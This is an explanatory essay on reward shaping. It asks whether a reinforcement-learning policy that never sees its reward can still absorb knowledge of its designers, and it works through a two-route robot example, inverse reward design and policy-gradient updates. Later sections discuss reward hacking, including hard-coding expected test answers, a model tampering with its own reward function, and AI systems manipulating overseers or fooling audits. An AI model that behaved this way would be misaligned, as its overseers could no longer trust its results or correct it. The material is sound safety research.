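# Can a policy that never observes its reward still learn about its designers from reward shaping?

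## Reward shaping, restricted systems and three routes for designer knowledge

Reinforcement learning methods train a computer system to make a series of decisions. Designers write a rule that scores what happens, rather than showing the system correct answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to raise its scores. Besides a score for finishing the task, designers usually add bonuses for progress, penalties for accidents and rules that end a bad attempt early. Researchers call the added bonuses and penalties reward shaping. Each addition reflects something the designers want, fear or know. Some AI safety researchers would like systems to know as little as possible about people, including the people who built them. But a system might learn about its designers from shaping, perhaps even if it never receives its scores as an input.

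### Rewards, returns and policies

The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent that acts on an environment one step at a time. The state is the situation at a given step, such as which cell of a building's floor plan a robot occupies. An action is a move available to the agent in that state. The policy is the part of the agent that maps observations to actions. In many current systems, the policy is a neural network, whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Each action yields a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt at the task that ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which there is no further reward.

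Training aims at the return, the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. Reaching a goal early is therefore worth more than reaching it late.

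*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the common case, in which a designer has a purpose in mind and gives a separate learning agent a signal that reflects the designer's preferences. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a reward function typically misses some of what its designer values, because the designer pictures particular scenarios while writing it and the agent then encounters others. A reward function therefore gives only partial, and sometimes misleading, information about its designers.

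### What designers add, and what the additions give away

A shaping term is anything a designer adds to the basic task reward to guide learning. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) writes the shaping term as F and the task reward as R. The agent trains on R + F, but its designers still judge it by R alone. Designers usually add F because R is sparse. A robot that earns a point only at the end of a long journey may wander for a long time before it earns anything, and a small bonus for each step in the right direction gives the training algorithm feedback sooner. A designer who adds a progress bonus reveals a belief about how to do the task, as well as a wish to see it done. Knox generally advises against this in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, arguing that a reward should measure outcomes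 and leave the method to the agent.

Bonuses can misfire. Bahrpeyma recounts a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that earned shaping reward for progress and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus again and again without reaching its goal. That failure motivated potential-based shaping, in which the added term has the form

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where s is the state before a move, s' is the state after it, and Φ, the potential, is a number that the designer assigns to each state, higher for more promising ones. Whatever the agent collects for entering a state it pays back on leaving, and under standard assumptions the set of optimal policies stays as it was. Plenty of shaping lacks this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions generated by language models, mentions penalties for stagnation among such terms, and warns that a bonus repeated at every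 step can favor longer episodes.

A penalty is a negative shaping term attached to an event. By adding one, a designer reveals that they thought the event could happen and that they want less of it. The size of the penalty shows roughly how much they want to avoid it. Knox reproduces a 2020 reward function for self-driving that gives +100 for reaching the goal, −50 for a collision or for running out of time, −10 for running a red light and −1 for ending in the wrong lane. Anyone who reads those numbers learns that the designers ranked a collision as much worse than running a red light and, oddly, gave it the same penalty as running out of time.

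It is often impossible to tell whether such penalties belong to R or to F. Knox and his colleagues reviewed 19 papers on self-driving and found shaping in 13. For the eight shaped designs they examined closely, they found no statement of which rewards were shaping and which were the real objective.

A termination rule works differently, by ending the episode and cutting off all later reward rather than by adding a number. *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of a simulated navigation run that stops when a collision occurs. The agent can lose a lot of reward this way. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that when episodes end early on success or failure, discounting can make maximizing the return favor a policy that succeeds sooner over a slower one with the same chance of success. A termination rule reveals which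 events the designer thinks should end the task, though sometimes it may reveal only that the designer wanted to save simulator time.

How much a finished reward function reveals about its designers depends partly on how they developed it. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) proposes deriving measurable outcomes from the task's fundamental objectives, selecting some of them as reward terms, then fitting the weight on each term to preferences elicited from an expert. The resulting terms and weights necessarily record what somebody wants. But when Knox and his colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error, which meant training an agent, looking at what it did, changing the reward and training again. A term added this way may exist only because an earlier agent did something its designers disliked, so the finished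 function can also contain evidence of past failures.

### A robot with a choice of two routes

For example, suppose a robot starts at cell S and earns +1 when it reaches cell G. Every other move earns 0, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9. The robot can take a three-move route through cell W or a five-move route that avoids W. Its only choice is which route to take at S.

On the short route the reward comes with the third move, so the return from S is 0.9² = 0.81. On the long route it comes with the fifth, so the return is 0.9⁴ = 0.6561. With no shaping, the short route's return is higher by 0.1539.

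But people work in W, so the designers would prefer the robot to stay out, and they add a penalty p for entering it. To speed up learning, they also add a progress bonus based on the potential Φ = −(moves to G)/10. At S the robot is at least three moves from G, so Φ = −0.3. One move along the short route raises Φ to −0.2 and earns a bonus of 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.3 = 0.12. One move along the long route leaves the robot four moves from G, so Φ falls to −0.4 and the bonus is 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.3 = −0.06. At S, the progress bonus therefore favors a step toward W, while the penalty discourages entering it.

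In a variant of the design, the designers replace the numerical penalty for W with a rule that ends the episode when the robot enters it. A robot that takes the short route then never collects the +1 at G, so that route is worth 0 before any progress bonus, while the long route is still worth 0.6561.

The robot's policy receives one input, the cell where the robot stands. The designers know that people work in W, and the only part of the training setup that reflects this is the penalty or the termination rule.

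### The case for systems without human models

The worry concerns systems far more capable than a robot that has learned to walk around an office. Kumar and Garrabrant set it out in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. They use "human models" to mean models of human values and preferences, or of other aspects of human thinking, such as a predictor of whether people will approve of a given outcome. They urged safety researchers to put more effort into systems that don't use human models.

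Kumar and Garrabrant argue that human modeling makes audits less independent. Suppose designers ask an advanced system for a mass transit plan, test it on data from an invented city, and find that the plan looks good. If the system has a model of transit but not of people, this is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it also has a model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the system fitted it to its judges. Human modeling raises the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity tells about another, between the system's outputs and the human judgment used to check them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the system to a student who prepares for an exam from past papers, whose score is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

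Kumar and Garrabrant concede that a weaker form of the problem remains without human models. Designers who reject flawed outputs and debug the system until they are satisfied will tend to end up with a system whose flaws they cannot spot. Trial-and-error reward design looks like the same process. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the pressure from this process to be milder than in a system that optimizes against its own model of the judges. That seems right, if only because designers repeat the process far less often.

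Their other main argument is about bugs. The first advanced system may differ from its intended design, so its designers should want nearby designs to be safe too. They argue that incorrect behavior seems less dangerous when it does not depend on knowledge of human preferences, and that the very worst outcomes depend on the information in human models. If a system has that knowledge, a flipped sign in its objective could turn it toward the things people most want to avoid. A psychological model of people would also make it easier for a faulty system to manipulate its overseers, and a system that cares about human values gives outsiders something to threaten.

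Both arguments depend on information, so in principle they apply to any information a system gets through shaping. In practice they apply only when the system could use that information. A robot that has learned a habit of avoiding one cell, for example, has gained very little that would help it fool an auditor.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not think that designers could keep human information out of a system entirely. Under the heading of implicit human models, they grant that even tasks that seem independent of people carry a little information about the human motivations behind them. A transit system is for people to ride, so the task is hard to state without describing them. Even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever devised them, and more if somebody tuned the puzzles to stand in for a human problem. Kumar and Garrabrant also say that their arguments are not meant to be decisive,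 and they list drawbacks to avoiding human models, one of which bears directly on shaping. A system with no model of people cannot work out what a vague request means, so its designers have to spell the task out as an explicit objective, which usually leaves out things that people care about. A common repair is to add another term to the objective. Designers who try hard to keep human information out of a system may therefore put a good deal of information about themselves into its reward.

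### Levels of knowledge, and how each could get out

"Designer knowledge" can be divided into three levels. The lowest is the behavior the designers wanted, which is that the robot should take the long route. The second is the terms they attached to the reward, for instance that entering W reduced it by p, and that a penalty rather than a termination rule made the shortcut unattractive. The highest is facts about the designers as agents: that somebody built the task, that they worry about the people in W, and that they take steps to prevent certain conduct.

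A policy can learn the wanted behavior without learning anything about the penalty or the designer behind it. Training is meant to produce that behavior, so someone who wants a restricted system, meaning an AI deliberately kept without knowledge of certain subjects, can hardly object to it. Knowing that there was a penalty on W is a second level of knowledge, and knowing that a designer was worried is a third. To infer the designer's worry from the penalty, a policy needs background knowledge. A policy trained only on cell positions has no obvious way to acquire it, since nothing in its inputs corresponds to a person. Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments apply mainly to this top level.

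Knowledge at any of these levels could be gained by three routes. On the analyst route, a person or an AI studies the reward design from outside and draws conclusions about whoever wrote it. The analyst may learn a lot, but the analysis doesn't add any of that knowledge to the trained policy.

In the gradient route, designer knowledge reaches the policy through its weights. Murphy writes the policy and the learning algorithm as separate functions. The policy is a_t = π(z_t; θ), where a_t is the action, z_t is the agent's internal state and θ stands for the weights. The learning algorithm is θ_t = A(θ_{t−1}, a_t, z_t, r_t). The reward r_t appears only in the second formula. In the methods that matter most here, A computes a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the expected return, and moves the weights that way. The robot's policy never receives p as an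 input, but p helped set the weights that determine the robot's path. Standard diagrams of reinforcement learning, such as those in Knox's slides, blur the distinction between policy and learning algorithm. They show one arrow, labelled "observation, reward", from the environment to an agent that contains both.

On the input route, the policy receives the rewards as input. Murphy's example is the bandit problem, a choice among options with unknown payouts, in which the agent acts on a running belief based on past observations, actions and rewards. A robot built this way that had once entered W would have −p in its history the next time it stood at S, and could change its choice without any change to its weights. Designers can close this route by withholding reward values, and anything computed from them, from the policy. The policy is then reward-blind, though its weights still come from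 training on those rewards.

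## What a human or AI analyst can infer from the reward design

An analyst can work from the reward code, its configuration files or its documentation. The code for the two-route robot might look like this:

```
def reward(cell, next_cell):
    r = 1.0 if next_cell == GOAL else 0.0
    if next_cell == STAFF_AREA:
        r -= p                   # people work here
    r += 0.9 * phi(next_cell) - phi(cell)
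    return r
```

The function returns one number per move, and the training algorithm uses only that number. A reader of the code can see the penalty p, the cell W (here called STAFF_AREA) and the potential Φ separately, which isn't possible by either of the other routes.

### What each part of the code supports

An analyst can learn about the designers as people mostly from the names and comments. If a programmer renamed STAFF_AREA to c7 and deleted the comment, training would produce the same robot, but an analyst would learn only that the designers disliked one cell. *When Names Disappear* (2025) gives an example in which a language model summarized a program's purpose when it saw the original names. After the researchers scrambled the variable and method names, the model narrated the code line by line, although the program's structure and behavior had not changed.

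Names can also mislead. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), a case study of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, found that the model kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code. If the robot's designers had copied their file from an older project, an analyst could infer a staff area that no longer exists.

The potential shows what the designers knew about the solution. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) studies the extreme case, in which an expert who already has the optimal policy and its expected returns designs rewards that help a learner reach that policy faster. The robot's Φ shows only that the designers could count the moves from each cell to G. Φ counts those moves along the route through W, which the designers want the robot to avoid. An analyst might guess that the designers wrote the progress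 bonus first and added the penalty after watching a robot cut through W. But the designers might equally have reused a standard distance function without thinking about it.

A termination rule marks W as a place where the attempt should end, but it doesn't specify how bad entering W is. In the robot's case, the short route loses its return of 0.81 under the rule. That figure comes from the reward for reaching G, so it would be the same whether the designers were trying to prevent a minor nuisance or a death.

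Coefficients seem to offer more, because they price one event in terms of another. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used them to work out how much risk published self-driving rewards tolerate. They compared a drive that reaches its destination, a drive that crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. If a reward function ranks these in the sensible order, there is a success probability q at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

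G(parked) = q · G(success) + (1 − q) · G(crash)

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, −20 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. Then q is 2/3, and driving has a higher expected return than staying parked whenever the car completes more than two trips per crash. Knox and colleagues could estimate these returns for nine published functions. In seven of them, a crash had a higher return than staying parked. Even under the most cautious of the nine, driving would have a higher expected return than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the researchers roughly estimated that drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers do in the United States.

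The designers were probably not as reckless as a literal reading of these numbers would suggest. One of the nine functions came from work on a racing video game. Knox and colleagues also discuss a more general explanation, which is that a large crash penalty can teach an unskilled policy to stop moving altogether, so designers who want the car to keep practicing have a reason to set the penalty low. Knox and colleagues think there are better ways around that problem, but a low penalty may still reflect a difficulty with training rather than indifference to crashes.

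### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a formal way to treat a written reward function as evidence about the designer's true objective, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice, an engineer, writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. The robot then meets lava, which her reward does not penalize. Because she did not have lava in mind when she wrote the reward, the missing penalty is no evidence that she would accept the robot driving through it.

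Their central assumption is that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behavior it produces in the training environment, judged by the true objective. They describe a trajectory by a list of features φ, such as how many cells of each terrain it crosses, and a reward function by a list of weights w on those features. The designer has true weights w* and writes down weights w̃. If φ̃ is the average feature list of a robot trained on w̃ in the training environment M, the likelihood of the written reward is

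P(w̃ | w*, M) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

where β expresses how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate w for the true weights:

P(w* = w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the analyst's prior. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a written reward supports w only if the behavior it produces scores well under w compared with the behavior the alternatives would have produced. Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for each alternative, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling some alternatives or by treating the robot's behavior under w̃ as demonstrations and applying existing methods for recovering rewards from behavior.

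The two-route robot shows what this model can extract from a penalty. Let c be the true cost, to the designers, of the robot entering W, and suppose that W is the first cell on the short route. By the designers' own standard the short route is then worth 0.81 − c and the long one 0.6561. To keep the sum small, suppose the designers had only two rewards to choose from, one for each route. The likelihood that they wrote the one that selects the long route is

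1 / (1 + exp(β(0.1539 − c)))

With β = 10, this is about 0.18 if c is 0, 0.97 if c is 0.5, and almost exactly 1 if c is 5. An analyst who sees the penalty should therefore favor c = 0.5 over c = 0 by a factor of about 5.5, but has almost no grounds for choosing between 0.5 and 5. The written value of p doesn't help, because p affects the model only through the robot's route, and a p of 0.5 and a p of 5 both send the robot the long way. An analyst can infer strong concern from a large penalty only by assuming that the designers used the number to state their priorities as well as to get the behavior. If the training building had no W, every value of c would explain the written reward equally well, and the analyst would be left with the prior.

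Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. One robot maximized the written reward literally. Another inferred a distribution over true rewards, sampled from it, and planned for the worst case in the sample. The second robot entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the first, even when it had no lava detector, saw only 50 noisy readings per cell, and was given a reward fitted to readings from the terrain the designer had remembered. Every method did considerably worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted cells into known terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

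The researchers chose the written rewards themselves, in some conditions at random, so the experiments don't show that real designers make the kind of mistakes the model assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their error model is simple and leaves out systematic biases, and that they would like to test it on people. They also point out that a robot this cautious would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

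The method assumes knowledge of which rewards the designer chose from and how an agent would respond to each, as the follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) sets out. An outside analyst who finds a reward file in a code repository may know neither, nor which environments the designer had in mind. The inference also depends on how the analyst models the designer. For example, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) assumes that the written reward is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. Under that assumption, an analyst could not explain a missing lava penalty by the absence of lava from the environment.

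### Making reward functions readable

Many reward functions are neural networks trained on human demonstrations or judgments. Unlike handwritten code, they have no separate lines, names or comments for an analyst to read. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) argue in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* that such a network may still be easier to understand than a policy, because objectives can be simple even when the means of achieving them are complex. Similarly, a passenger may know that a car will arrive at the airport without being able to predict the driver's turns.

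Researchers trained networks to reproduce known rewards, then studied them with handmade test inputs and saliency maps, which show which parts of the input most affect the output. In one grid world, the true reward was 1 for reaching a goal block. The maps suggested that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. When the researchers removed the block from the image, the network output a reward close to 1, and when they added many blocks, the reward was negative. An analyst might wrongly conclude that the designers disliked goal blocks, but the rule was an accident of learning. In a modified world with two goals, the network's outputs were badly wrong, yet policies trained on them earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct reward. An accurate description of a reward function can therefore mislead an analyst about both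 the behavior it teaches and what its designers wanted.

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, simplify a reward before a person inspects it. Since potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, they search over potentials for the equivalent reward with the fewest large values, or the smoothest one. In 10 × 10 grid worlds, they added several kinds of shaping to a simple reward, including shaping from a random potential, and their method recovered something close to the original. It helped much less with grid-world rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons, which stayed noisy.

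This helps someone who wants to know what the task is, but it removes part of the evidence about the designers. In the robot example, it would be meant to remove the progress bonus, which is the only sign in the reward that the designers had counted the moves to G.

### Language models as readers of rewards

Recent work uses language models as analysts. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses them to write reward code that accounts for an expert's recorded behavior and that people can inspect. A reward model is a network that scores a language model's answers during training. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains another model to describe in plain language what a reward model favors. The system rewrites answers and uses the resulting changes in score to improve its explanations, which help identify biases in the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026) provides tools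 for tracing such scores to a reward model's internal components. All of this work examines what earns reward, but doesn't establish who wanted it rewarded or why.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) comes closer to a test of intentions. It examines training in which a model earns reward when its code passes a set of tests, and looks for tests that accept code that doesn't solve the stated problem. In 19.4% of 873 training examples from one dataset, code had passed the tests but behaved differently from the intended fix on a case the problem described. But when the researchers compared the audit's flags with models' leaderboard scores, unchecked flags did about as well as random ones. A language model's opinion that a reward misses its purpose is therefore weak evidence until someone runs the code.

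Nobody appears to have measured how accurately a language model can infer facts about designers from their reward code. Evidence on human readers is also thin. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) found no comprehensive way of assessing how well people understand a reward function. In a later user study, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), practitioners reviewed another person's preferences and then chose between reward functions to suit them, in one condition by looking only at the functions. An analyst would instead have to infer the preferences. A direct test seems feasible. Researchers could collect reward functions whose designers had recorded their reasons, withhold the reasons, and score a model's guesses against them.

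### Numbers that nobody meant

Such a test would probably show large errors on coefficients, because many coefficients are just the values at which tuning stopped. When Knox and colleagues wrote to the teams behind self-driving papers, all eight that described their process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent drove acceptably. A designer may have chosen a weight of 0.3 only because 0.2 and 0.5 trained badly. Designers can have good reason to work this way. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) recounts, Singh and colleagues argued in 2009 that the best reward for training may differ from the standard the designer uses to judge the result. A well-chosen reward can therefore be a poor guide to what its designer values.

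Some reward values in a company's training code come from outside the company. Roy notes that most reinforcement learning research uses established benchmarks with predefined reward functions. An analyst who reads a benchmark's penalties in that code learns about the people who built the benchmark, but learns nothing about the company except that it adopted their work.

Language models now also write reward functions. In systems such as *Eureka* (2023), a model proposes reward code and revises it based on the results of a training run. Most of Eureka's rewards were only weakly correlated with human-written ones, and they usually trained better policies. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found a closer resemblance on ten robot-arm tasks. On a scale where 0 means the same optimal policies and random rewards score 0.65, rewards from three of the methods were about 0.2 from the benchmark's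 own. Revision rarely brought them closer. Between the first and fifth rounds, the distance fell significantly in one of 40 method-task combinations and rose in ten. Later rounds mainly tuned coefficients, so the coefficients reflect what trained well.

A model-generated reward still contains some designer knowledge, because somebody wrote the task description, but that knowledge is mixed with the model's own tendencies. The reward can also miss what the designer asked for. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* that policies trained on such rewards often reach the goal while departing from the instructions. The comments also need checking, because the stated design idea and the code can diverge. *RF-Agent* (2026) has its model summarize each reward function again after the code runs for this reason.

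For these reasons, an analyst can usually trust the list of penalized events more than the size of each penalty. In the robot's case, the STAFF_AREA line is decent evidence that somebody thought about people in W, whatever the value of p.

### Who has to be able to read the design

The robot in Lavaland does its own analysis, using the written reward, a description of the training environment and a built-in model of how designers choose rewards. The two-route robot has none of these, and its policy would act the same way even if every reward file were displayed nearby.

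The analyst route matters only if the restricted system, or something that communicates with it, can read the reward design. A system that can read text might find the reward code in a repository it works on, or a published account of its own training among its documents. Published accounts often omit details. Only one of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely gave a thorough description of the reward, discount factor, termination conditions and length of a time step, and Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details from the authors. Some agents also open scores or grader files during a task, but that belongs with the input route. A system without file access could still learn about the design if a person or another AI had read it and mentioned it in a message.

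## How reward changes the weights of a policy that never sees it

The two-route robot can't read its reward file, so the penalty on W can affect it only through the training step.

### The policy gradient

Many reinforcement learning systems adjust their weights by a method called the policy gradient. Write π(a|s; θ) for the probability that the policy takes action a in state s when its weights are θ. Let τ stand for one whole episode, meaning the sequence of states and actions, and let R(τ) be the return of that episode. Training tries to raise the expected return

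J(θ) = Σ_τ P(τ; θ) R(τ)

where P(τ; θ) is the probability that the episode τ occurs. The weights affect this sum only through P. The policy influences which episodes are likely, but the return of any given episode is a fixed number. The gradient is therefore

∇J(θ) = Σ_τ R(τ) ∇P(τ; θ)

Nobody can compute this sum directly for a realistic task, because it runs over every possible episode. The identity ∇P = P ∇log P turns it into an average, which the training algorithm can estimate from a sample of episodes:

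∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ) ]

The probability of an episode is a product of three kinds of factor: the probability of the starting state, the probability of each action, and the probability of each next state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the action terms depend on θ, so the others drop out of the gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t; θ) ]

The algorithm therefore needs only the numbers that the reward function returned, not a map of the building or a copy of the reward function.

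Two changes make the estimate less noisy. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so practitioners replace R(τ) with G_t, the return from step t onward. They also subtract a baseline b(s_t), usually an estimate of the return expected from that state. Subtracting it makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of the available actions always add up to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero. What is left, A_t = G_t − b(s_t), is the advantage, or how much better the action's return was than expected. The update is then

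θ ← θ + α Σ_t A_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t; θ)

where α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Each term in the update is the gradient of log π multiplied by the advantage. The gradient is the direction that would make the chosen action more likely in that state, and the algorithm computes it from the state, the action and the current weights, without using the reward. The reward enters through the advantage, which is a single number for each action, even in a network with billions of weights. That number determines how far to move along the gradient and whether to move forward or back.

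### One update at the robot's choice

Suppose the robot's policy has a single weight θ, and that it takes the short route from S with probability

π(short|S) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ))

At the start θ is 0, so the robot takes each route half the time. The gradient of log π is 1 − π(short|S) = 0.5 for the short route and −π(short|S) = −0.5 for the long one. The learning rate is 1, W is again the first cell on the short route, and the penalty p is 0.5. There is no progress bonus yet.

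The robot happens to take the short route, so its return is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. The expected return at S is the average of the two routes, (0.31 + 0.6561)/2 ≈ 0.483, so the advantage is about −0.173. The update changes θ by −0.173 × 0.5 ≈ −0.087, and the probability of the short route falls from 0.5 to about 0.478. If the robot had taken the long route, the advantage would have been +0.173 and the gradient −0.5, so θ would still have changed by about −0.087.

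Without the penalty, the short route's return would have been 0.81 and its advantage about +0.077, so the probability of taking it would have risen to about 0.51. The designers' worry about people in W affects this update only by lowering that advantage from about +0.077 to −0.173.

The progress bonus has even less effect here than the penalty. It adds 0.3 to the return of both routes and therefore to the expected return, so it acts as a baseline and does not change the advantage.

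Different designs can also produce identical updates. The short route is worth 0 both under the termination rule and under a penalty of 0.81. If the robot makes the same random choices in both cases, it ends training with exactly the same θ, so no one could tell from θ whether the designers had penalized the robot for entering W or had ended the episode there.

### Whether a trained policy is after reward

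Ringer (2023) argues without mathematics, in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, that a model never receives reward as an input. In his account of the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model acts in a batch of episodes, a reward function scores them, and gradient descent makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. The model takes part only in the acting. If it were conscious, it would wake with no memories, act for a while, black out and wake again slightly altered. Ringer therefore describes reward as working by selection rather than by incentive. He compares training to asking 100 dogs to sit and breeding the ones that do, without giving any dog a biscuit, and objects to comparing it to giving a dog biscuits for sitting.

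The breeding comparison leaves out the gradient. A breeder has to wait for a better dog to be born, while the policy-gradient update computes how each weight affected the action and changes that weight accordingly. But Ringer is right that the policy never receives the reward.

Ringer applies the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. Ringer argues that the reward had selected equally for "move towards the coin" and "always move to the right". Incentives could explain the result in much the same way, so the example is weak evidence for his framing. It does show that designers can build a wish into the reward without the policy learning it, since the agent's behavior after the coin moved gave no sign that they wanted it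 to get the coin.

Ringer says his post largely rewrites part of Alex Turner's 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner considers only policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. He argues that agents trained this way will not come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He calls an agent that did so a reward optimizer. It would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward.

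Turner also suggests thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater", because it changes the network. He argues that a reward function is not a statement of how good outcomes are. In a separate discussion of terminology, he says that, strictly speaking, a policy gradient raises certain logits in certain situations. A logit is a raw score that a network converts into the probability of an action, and the robot's θ is one such score. Turner regards shaping as the most prominent counterexample to the view that rewards express what a designer ultimately prefers. For instance, the robot's progress bonus serves only to speed up training.

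Turner's main example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the robot does this, its network is presumably processing information about trash and cans, so the update strengthens the computations that find trash and carry it away. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button if it later worked out that the button triggers updates, since no update has ever strengthened a computation aimed at getting updates. Theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge to a reward-maximizing policy, but he replies that their conditions fail in practice, because a real-world agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

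### The argument from selection

Critics of Turner's essay largely accept his description of the update but dispute what follows from it. Gradient descent favors whatever earns more reward. Real reward functions are imperfect, so the action that completes the task is sometimes not the one that scores highest. A system that understands its situation well and picks the action it expects to score highest will therefore tend to outscore one that tries to do the task. On this view, training should favor thinking about reward, even though the reward is never an input.

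Ajeya Cotra argues similarly in the *Appendices* to her essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She allows that a model trained on a narrow set of tasks might lose little by following simple heuristics. But if the tasks are very diverse and include many tricky cases, she thinks figuring out how to maximize reward in the current episode probably works better than a heuristic such as doing something basically reasonable. She expects this advantage to grow the more often the model faces situations unlike any it has seen.

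Cotra also puts the burden of proof on those who expect that a powerful model will not learn to play for reward, because she thinks they are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent consistently falls short. It would shift her view if researchers rewarded a model that can recognize red for approaching red objects and correctly predicted that it would approach purple ones instead. They would have to repeat this kind of success many times in different domains.

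In his essay, Turner responds to the selection argument by pointing out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who mainly try to maximize it. He adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward in training. If an agent earns reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

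That answer holds only until training includes episodes in which an agent can score well without doing the task. A policy that tracks the score then has an advantage over one that does the task, and the critics' argument applies. The disagreement seems to be about how often that happens and whether gradient descent can reach the score-tracking policy from where the network starts. Neither question matters for the two-route robot, because it has only two possible choices and one weight, and nothing in it could represent a score.

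Language models are a harder case because their initial training on text gives them a great deal of knowledge before reinforcement learning begins. The RLHF Book divides later training into instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers. By the time a reward affects its weights, a language model has already been trained on text about rewards and about AI systems that pursue them.

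Turner argued in 2022 that reward-seeking would have to arise early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that an agent would not know about reward so early. In a later essay on reward hacking, he withdraws that argument for language models and considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a model will optimize reward directly. He still predicts that standard reinforcement learning will not produce such a model spontaneously. He argues that what people call reward hacking is almost always specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended solution that scores well. For example, it might write the expected test answers into a program instead of solving the problem. A model can do this without pursuing the reward signal itself.

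As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic experiment in which, by his count, a model modified its own reward function in 8 of 33,000 trials. That low rate counts against a strong general tendency to tamper, but the experiment tested only tampering. Turner acknowledges that a model could choose actions because they maximize reward without changing the reward function. Researchers have no reliable test for this motive because different motives can produce the same behavior. Even a model that writes about getting high reward may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well.

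A comment on *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* takes what seems a sensible middle position, comparing reinforcement learning without a model of the environment to the way language models learn from text. Training on text reduces a measure of prediction error, but the resulting model has learned rules of thumb that happen to keep the error low and does not reason about the error itself. A policy could likewise earn high reward by following rules of thumb, without reasoning about reward.

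### Motives and information

Ringer's claim is about what a policy receives and Turner's is about what it values, not how much information the weights contain. The final weights depend on the starting weights, the observations, the actions and the advantages. If the designers change p, the advantages change, and the final weights usually change too. Each episode can supply only a limited number of bits about the reward, but neither argument implies that the total is zero.

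The critics' claim doesn't settle the matter either. A language model that tries to score well on every task may have learned only that graders exist and that guessing what they want is a good strategy. In the two-route building, it would have to guess the penalty on W. But a small network that predicts the return from each route may store the effect of the penalty to several decimal places, even though it has no meaningful goals.

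Showing that a restricted system does not seek reward therefore gives its designers no evidence that it lacks information about how they set the reward. The algorithm they used is a better guide to whether it has that information.

### What each algorithm stores

A pure policy-gradient network stores preferences among actions. As the robot's training continues with p = 0.5, θ keeps falling and the probability of the short route approaches 0. The final value of θ depends on the gap between the two returns, the learning rate and the length of training, so nobody could recover 0.31 or 0.6561 from θ alone.

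Designers often add a critic, a network that learns to predict returns and so supplies the baseline. Its training reduces the squared error

(V(s_t) − G_t)²

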